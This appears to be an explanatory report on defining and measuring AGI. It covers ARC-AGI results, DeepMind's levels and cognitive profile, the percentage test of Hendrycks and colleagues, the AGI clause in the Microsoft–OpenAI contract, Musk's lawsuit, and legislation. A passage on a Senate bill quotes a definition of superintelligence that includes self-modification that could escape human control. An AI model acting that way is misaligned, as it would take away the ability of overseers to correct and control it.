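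ARC Prize (2025) linked progress in 2024 to "AI reasoning systems", which work through a problem before answering, and progress in 2025 to "refinement loops", in which a system keeps revising its own attempt. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that does both. For the grid puzzles, several agents running on an open language model each write and test small programs that might reproduce the rule, and another process checks and corrects their answers. In the games, each agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

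However, the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't measure intelligence as Chollet defined it, because new rules stop solvers from practising the answers but don't equalise their prior experience. The language models at the top of the list have trained on a huge amount of human writing, whereas Vakde's small model trained for an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles and got 44% on ARC-AGI-1. By Chollet's definition, the small model's performance might well be the more intelligent one. Vakde considers the benchmark still unsolved if one counts how much data a system needs. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that cost-efficiency also varied, by a factor of more than a thousand among systems with similar accuracy.

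### One model, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard setup, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize obtained the higher score with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long. With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median for people who finished the level.

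ARC Prize introduced the adapter after a dispute about an earlier model. GPT-5.6 had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this low score to the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes both figures. The standard setup seems reasonable for comparing models with each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since they can remember their reasoning between moves.

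The choice of setup affects which model comes first. With adapters, OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7%. With the standard setup, according to Faisal, Fable wins by 81.2% to 70.3%. Much the same happened to agents A and B, except that there the programming language changed the weights of the games, while here the software between the model and the game changes how well the model can play. Bennett's objection to scoring software on its own applies directly.

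ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Astra is already more efficient than people in these games if efficiency means using few actions, but it may be far less efficient if it means cost. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, which at ARC Prize's rates would pay members of the public to play more than a thousand games.

### Why a near-perfect score did not settle the question

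OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that there is almost nothing left to gain on the test. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it had warned when it launched the test that saturation would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, likewise found the result impressive but no proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task". Aguilera Briones had already raised the more general worry that ARC-AGI might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

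ARC Prize reasonably treats a low score as more informative than a high one. If untrained people can solve something and a system can't, the system lacks a skill that humans can acquire, so by ARC Prize's definition it is not AGI. A high score shows only that the system has that particular skill. Similarly, a single pattern proves that a sequence is not random, but passing any number of checks does not prove that it is. By ARC Prize's own account, systems also still have some room to fail, because it expects a future AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, and the best score with that setup is still 81.2%.

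Nobody can list every skill a human can acquire, so there is always another test to make. ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will require solvers to create genuinely new ideas. ARC Prize had said in advance that ARC-AGI-3 would not be the last test, which weakens the complaint that it is moving the goalposts. A more serious concern is whether ordinary people will find ARC-AGI-4 easy. The earlier tests were meaningful because people with no training could pass them. If most people fail the new one, a model's failure will no longer show that it falls short of human ability.

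ARC-AGI-3 comes close to meeting one of the two conditions for a technical term, because people who disagree about AGI can run the same model with the same setup and should get similar scores. But neither they nor ARC Prize accept the score as the meaning of "AGI". A week after the Astra launch, AGI Society stated that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

The "AGI" in "ARC-AGI" is therefore best read as naming the test's purpose, like "cancer" in the name of a research charity. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the work would succeed if it drew some researchers away from beating humans at tests of skill and towards broader, human-like abilities. By that standard, it has done well. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI, and 8,466 teams entered the 2026 competitions. The drawback of the name is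 that readers could take a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI to mean that a system is 99.9% of the way to AGI.

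## Definitions that score AI against human abilities

ARC-AGI tests only the ability to work out unfamiliar rules. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to cover the whole range of human mental abilities. They compare AI with people on each ability and reserve "AGI" for a system that reaches a stated human level. The two best-known attempts are a grid of levels from Google DeepMind and a percentage score from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

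### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions, including Gubrud's and OpenAI's, and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. It need not be conscious or think like a person.
- Require both generality and performance.
- Count mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks should include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
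- Judge potential. A system that could do a job counts even if the law stops anyone from employing it.
- Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score automatically.
- Describe stages on the way to AGI, as engineers do for self-driving cars, instead of a single finishing line.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues used the second principle to reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, isn't good enough yet. Agüera y Arcas has not changed his mind. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser for the September 2026 Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

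Morris and colleagues rate each system on both scales. Generality is either narrow or general, and performance has five levels.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
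| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, a system must do as well as the median person who is literate and fluent in English. Todd's 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* gives a good reason for this choice: employers hire people who can do the job rather than hiring at random.

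A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the best language models could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues judged them still Emerging on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, and so called them "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" best matched what most people, including coauthor Legg, had meant by AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to "Exceptional AGI". The label "Emerging AGI" is unfortunate because some readers will take it to mean a kind of AGI and others something that isn't AGI yet.

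Morris and colleagues also did not say which tasks a tester should use, whether any are compulsory, or what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also fail at some things. A tester can show that a system is not Competent AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't, but there is no agreed number of successes that would show that it is.

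The grid has only two settings for generality, so it puts a chess program in the same column as a system that can do a third of all office work. According to *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and proposed five grades instead, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

Even so, the levels have caught on to some extent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI", but describes that level as "median human-level" performance. This is a much lower bar than the median of skilled adults, since the median human can't program at all. According to Todd, a 2025 update of the levels still placed AI at Emerging. Todd agreed, arguing that AI was worse than almost all humans at tasks such as managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days. Todd was judging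 models such as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the list of tasks that the grid lacked. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory of human abilities on which they based the test.

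That theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), after three psychologists. Over the past century, researchers have given large numbers of people many different mental tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. Someone who remembers long lists of digits will probably remember long lists of words too, which suggests that one ability lies behind both. CHC arranges these abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, fewer, broader ones above them, and general intelligence, or *g*, at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

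Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total. The table gives an example of what each involves and the points they awarded to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
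| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what yesterday's conversation was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
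| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has parts with their own weights. In retrieval, for example, fluency is worth six points and not hallucinating is worth four. Both models got four points for fluency and none for not hallucinating.

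These scores are now old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition had no score for any model after GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

New scores would not reflect all the progress since then. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so even a model that can solve famous research problems can't score higher. In September 2026, as AGI Society noted, OpenAI put forward a solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, and credited it to an internal model. Hendrycks and colleagues limited the score deliberately, because they want to know whether AI has the abilities of an educated person, and they leave anything beyond that to other measures. The upper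 levels of DeepMind's grid could include such a model.

A score of 100% is also more demanding than the one-sentence definition suggests. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many well-educated adults would miss both. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test. That is a higher standard than having a college degree, and most well-educated adults would not meet it.

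### How to combine the ten scores

Suppose a system scores 100% in eight of the ten abilities and zero in the other two. Its average is 80%, but its geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, is zero. A second system that scores 80% in every ability has both an average and a geometric mean of 80%.

The choice matters even when no score is zero. The harmonic mean, in the last column, punishes low scores more severely still.

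| System | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in all ten | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% in eight, 10% in two | 82% | 63% | 36% |
| 100% in eight, 0% in two | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The system with two very weak abilities scores slightly higher on average than the one that gets 80% in everything, but much lower on the other two measures.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability holds back the others. Fourati uses a formula that covers all three kinds of mean:

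M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. The formula gives the average when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. By this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58%, the figure Fourati uses, to 24%.

This replaces one arbitrary choice with others. GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because every zero is replaced with a floor of one millionth. With a floor of one thousandth, the result would be about 31%. Fourati also points out that 24% is fairly close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2 at the time, which were between 10% and 18%. That is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no common unit.

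Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection that a high total can hide a serious weakness. They compare a mind to an engine, which is only as good as its weakest part, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They provide the total for convenience and recommend publishing all ten scores with it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, uses a similar example against them, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent at all.

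Under this definition, a system counts as AGI only if it scores 100%. To do that it must have full marks in every ability, so its score is 100% whichever kind of mean is used. The dispute over averages is therefore only about how to describe systems that fall short of AGI.

### Which abilities to include

The same argument answers objections to the weights, but not to the choice of abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body it controls. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but gives sensing and movement half the weight in its measure of generality. A system with perfect marks for thinking and none for sensing and movement would score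 50%.

Small differences in how people divide the mind into abilities also affect the total. McGrew's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of their score. If they had counted it once and kept the weights equal, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable and say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth.

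A more basic reason to doubt the list is that CHC theory comes from correlations between people's abilities, which may not hold for machines. A child who multiplies quickly is probably good at other kinds of arithmetic, but a pocket calculator may only be able to multiply. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check whether psychological tests were valid for computers before using them this way. GPT-4 scored eight points out of ten for general knowledge and none for reasoning, which would be odd in a person and suggests they were right to worry.

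Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by testing the narrow abilities separately, so they don't have to infer one from another. They also tell testers to reword questions, in case a company has trained its model on them. But this doesn't show that the human categories are the right ones for AI. Memory is the clearest example. A language model can keep a long document in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, or search for facts it doesn't know. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", which hide the lack of a real long-term memory. They argue that large context windows take a lot of computation and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

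DeepMind's researchers have since taken a different view in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They note that short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain and may not be relevant to AI, so they ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this creates difficulties. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz tests its searching rather than its memory, and a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they require the people in the comparison to have the same tools.

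DeepMind's approach seems better for defining AGI. If an assistant reliably uses notes to recall last month's conversation, most users would say that it remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues may well be right that such workarounds break down on long tasks, but testers can check this by setting long tasks.

### A profile instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues, who again include Morris and Legg, divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight of them are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The evaluation has three steps:

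1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system beats.

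The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues say that lagging behind people in any faculty would show that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence. A system above the median in all ten would probably cope well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues don't say which of these systems would be AGI, and they would want further checks even on the one at the 99th percentile.

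A profile removes the need to weigh reasoning against memory, but someone still has to combine the task scores within each faculty. The choice of sample also changes the standard. Most adults who have finished secondary school can't program, so a system that writes clumsy code would beat the median of this sample. To count as Competent at programming in the 2023 grid, it would have to match the median programmer. The same code could therefore be rated differently under the two definitions, even though they come from the same company and share some authors.

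Nobody can yet apply the method in full, because many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in March, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and at the same time launched a public competition to design the missing tests.

### Whether these definitions make AGI operational

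The 2023 grid gives neither tasks nor a pass mark, so it is not an operational definition. It is useful mainly as a vocabulary, because a speaker who says "Competent AGI" instead of "AGI" has at least specified which people AI must match. Burnell and colleagues describe most of a procedure but don't say what result would count as AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest. They specify tasks, points and a pass mark, and anybody can do the grading by hand. They consider this an advantage because testers can use the best questions available instead of a fixed set that companies learn to beat. The drawback is that graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues expect estimates to differ and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. That is tolerable for telling 27% from 57%, but the definition reserves "AGI" for a perfect score, so a strict grader could withhold the term over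 a single point. An obvious next step would be for several independent teams to grade the same 2026 model and compare their results.

These definitions don't compete, because they measure different things. Aguilera Briones compares the grid, the percentage score and Chollet's work on efficient learning, and concludes that they are "three quantities", not three estimates of one. People confuse the quantities when they switch definitions mid-argument. For example, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. That claim borrows the comparison with a well-educated adult from Hendrycks and colleagues, but drops their requirement that AI match that adult at everything on the list.

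In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for evaluating definitions of AGI before anyone applies them to machines. The evaluator rates a definition on five criteria, then asks who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones reasons that a definition of AGI may one day trigger a regulation, and that governments shouldn't simply adopt one from the companies they regulate. DeepMind's staff, for example, wrote two of the definitions in this section, and DeepMind would benefit from being the first to meet them. That is a good reason for Burnell and colleagues to want independent checks, though it doesn't make the definitions wrong.

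A term can have several definitions and still be useful. The United States publishes six unemployment rates, which differ in whether they count people who have given up looking for work or can find only part-time jobs. Economists manage well because they say which rate they mean and because one of the six is official. AGI has no official definition, but people who write about it could easily say which one they mean. "GPT-5 is not AGI" is not a technical statement until the speaker picks a definition, but "GPT-5 scored 57% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues" is one, because somebody could check it.

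## AGI in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract and in law

OpenAI and Microsoft did agree on a definition of AGI, at least between themselves, and for almost seven years billions of dollars depended on it. They took it from the charter that OpenAI published in 2018. The charter's requirement that AGI "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" leaves three questions open:

- Which work? "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Imagine an economy of 60 carers who earn $20,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $60,000 each. An AI that outperforms only the office workers can do 40% of the jobs, but 67% of the work as measured by wages.
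- Which humans? The AI might have to beat the average person, the average person in that job, or the best one.
- Who decides, and on what evidence? The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the problem that legal or ethical concerns could slow a system's use, in which case there would be little evidence from real workplaces.

This much vagueness is acceptable in a mission statement, but the charter also makes one promise that depends on the term. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply that, OpenAI would need to define AGI and forecast the rival's chance of building it in that time.

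OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" (*Our vision for the future of AGI*). When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment, it described a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The 2019 standard is much higher than the charter's, since most paid work doesn't require a world expert.

### A licence for everything short of AGI

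Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a trial. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

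OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's own summary, which says that AGI "is excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft would apparently have kept its rights to older models but had no claim on the new one. Some later accounts describe all of Microsoft's rights as lapsing. Either way, OpenAI stood to gain. The technology writer M.G. Siegler points out that the board could have given the AGI away or shut it off.

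OpenAI warned investors about this kind of outcome before the Microsoft deal. In a 2018 term sheet, it advised them to think of an investment as a donation, because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

The vague definition did little harm in 2019 because no system was anywhere near meeting it.

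### A test measured in profits

By 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies made a new agreement. They did not publish it, but in December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion in total (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

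OpenAI limited what those investors could earn, so under this test a declaration could come only when the company was able to pay them in full. The test therefore protected Microsoft, which could have expected its money by the time a declaration freed OpenAI from its obligations. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning papers from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion.

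The profit test is less operational than it looks. Accountants can count profits, but the test depends on the "ability" to generate them, which somebody would have to predict. Profit also doesn't measure how general a system's abilities are. A narrow program might earn $100 billion by discovering several best-selling drugs. It is also possible for a machine with every human ability to earn nothing, if its owner gave it away. The threshold was a repayment term, and calling it "AGI" made it sound like a scientific milestone.

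The profit test does not seem to have settled when OpenAI could declare AGI. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Futurism, that Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare it, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. Microsoft wanted the clause removed, according to OODA Loop's summary of the same report. OpenAI was not obviously about to make $100 billion, so the older wording probably still applied to some extent. Fortune (2025) likewise describes OpenAI as having had sole power to decide, and Microsoft as worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

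### A panel, then a cap

In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement as part of a restructuring that gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's for-profit business. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify it. In April 2026 they amended the agreement again, so that none of its terms depended on AGI. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) announced.

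| | October 2025 terms, if the panel verified AGI | October 2025 terms, if it did not | April 2026 terms, AGI or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | No further share of revenue | Continue | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End | End after 2030 | Not announced |
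| Microsoft's exclusive rights | End | Continue | Already ended |

Microsoft gained the most from the first revision. OpenAI's board could no longer vote to cut it off, and even a verified AGI would not have ended Microsoft's access to new models. OpenAI would still have gained from a verified declaration, mainly because it could have stopped sharing revenue. The share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On a hypothetical $50 billion in annual revenue, the panel's verdict would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year.

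The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not named the panel's members, given its criteria or stated what AGI meant. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, as The Decoder also reported. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not disclose the definition (OpenAI, 2026). A declaration of AGI would have had the same effects as before. The statement mainly benefited Microsoft, by confirming that OpenAI's deals with companies such as Amazon did not reduce Microsoft's rights.

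Two months later the companies made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was dead, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that AGI no longer had a contractual role. But The Daily Star reports that Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also depend on AGI or a stock market listing.

### Why dates and a cap replaced the word

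The companies gave general reasons, such as "greater predictability". The more specific reason is probably that AGI was no longer a remote possibility. If a model might soon be a borderline case, each side has a strong financial reason to interpret the definition in its own favor. Independent experts would have removed the conflict of interest, but they would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. It is easier to verify that 2030 has ended or that payments have reached a cap.

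The cap also limits what OpenAI pays Microsoft, as the AGI clause had done. GeekWire, citing a report by The Information, puts the limit at $38 billion. At $10 billion a year, OpenAI would reach it in a little under four years, before the payments were due to end anyway. The 2023 profit test had worked similarly by letting investors collect a fixed amount before the deal could end. The April agreement kept a financial limit but dropped the claim that reaching it was related to intelligence.

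Both companies had commercial reasons to drop the clause, besides the difficulty of defining AGI. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Microsoft's competitors, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, quotes the analyst David Berry, who thought that both companies benefited from a general shift towards using several suppliers. They might have traded away a clear clause for the same reasons, but an unclear clause is hard to value, which gave both of them another reason to drop it.

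### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

A California state court nearly had to decide what the contract meant after Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company in early 2024. Musk argued that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to work for the benefit of humanity. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024) reported that he also asked the court to determine whether GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, might be AGI. If it was, Microsoft's licence should not have covered it.

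This was a clever use of the clause, because a provision meant to protect OpenAI from Microsoft now forced OpenAI to deny that it had already achieved its own goal of building AGI. OpenAI's *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024) quoted Musk's description of AGI as "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human" and said that the technology did not have such intelligence.

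That description was much easier to meet than the contract's. GPT-4 could attempt a wide variety of tasks, arguably "like a human". It would have been far harder to argue that it outperformed people at most paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it only 27% on their test. The court would therefore have had to decide which definition applied before weighing the evidence about GPT-4. Even then, the judge might not have wanted to test the model, because the contract left the decision to OpenAI's board. A more natural legal question was whether the board had decided honestly.

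Neither question got an answer. Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months later, and the trial in spring 2026 was mainly about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use donations for their intended purpose. AGI was still part of the argument because OpenAI's articles of incorporation say its purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that a for-profit arm was acceptable as long as it ceased to exist once AGI was "figured out".

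But the trial mostly avoided the concept. According to The Information, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. She could ask whether OpenAI had broken its promises to a donor without defining AGI, but she might have needed a definition if Musk had won and she had to order OpenAI to keep its mission.

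On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the verdict does not establish what AGI means or whether GPT-4 qualified. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

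### Laws that mention AGI or superintelligence

The US Congress has put AGI into a statute without defining it. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study which technologies could lead to AGI and whether adversaries are pursuing it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The section does define "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

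A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Lawfare quotes a definition from an earlier version of the act, which covered systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Omitting the definition probably made little difference, because officials can study a loosely defined possibility, and nobody loses a licence or pays a fine if they disagree about whether a system is AGI. The committee's remit also covers advanced AI in general, so it can examine a worrying system without first deciding whether it is AGI.

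The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, does contain a definition, but of "artificial superintelligence". To qualify, an AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods in open-ended settings.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains.
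- It can change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The second characteristic nearly matches the definition of AGI in the earlier version of the defence act. In the same year, legislators in the same Congress used almost the same comparison with humans to define "AGI" and "superintelligence", which most researchers keep apart. The other two characteristics make the bill's definition stricter, but it still doesn't require an AI to be greatly superior to people, which is what "superintelligence" usually means. A system could meet the bill's definition by equalling humans in most domains, if it was also autonomous and able to modify itself.

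The bill's main obligations apply, regardless of that definition, to developers of any "advanced" system, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing the system, and could face fines of at least $1 million a day if they did not. Like the defence act, the bill uses the disputed term for planning, directing officials to study how likely superintelligence is and propose what the government should do about it.

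### The European Union's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI" models, defined as those that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition also leaves borderline cases unclear, but like the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, it involves no comparison with people.

Stricter duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer. A common estimate of the total multiplies the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model, by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10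 trillion tokens comes to

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

and is over the threshold. A model half that size, trained on the same text, is under it. The developer can work this out before training starts, and a regulator can check it from the company's records.

Computing power is only a rough measure of what legislators care about, because a company with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The act therefore lets officials use their judgement. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

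Microsoft and OpenAI had also relied on a measurable quantity, even while their contract still had an AGI clause. Their October 2025 agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI independently, but limited how much computing power it could use for this before AGI was declared.

### Whether a vague word can still have legal force

A vague word can still be useful in law. Drivers must take "reasonable" care, though no statute lists everything this requires. The Daily Star compares AGI to obscenity, about which US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart wrote, "I know it when I see it". Courts can work with such words because judges have no stake in the outcome and earlier decisions show how to treat similar cases. After thousands of lawsuits over car accidents, lawyers can usually predict what a court will find unreasonable.

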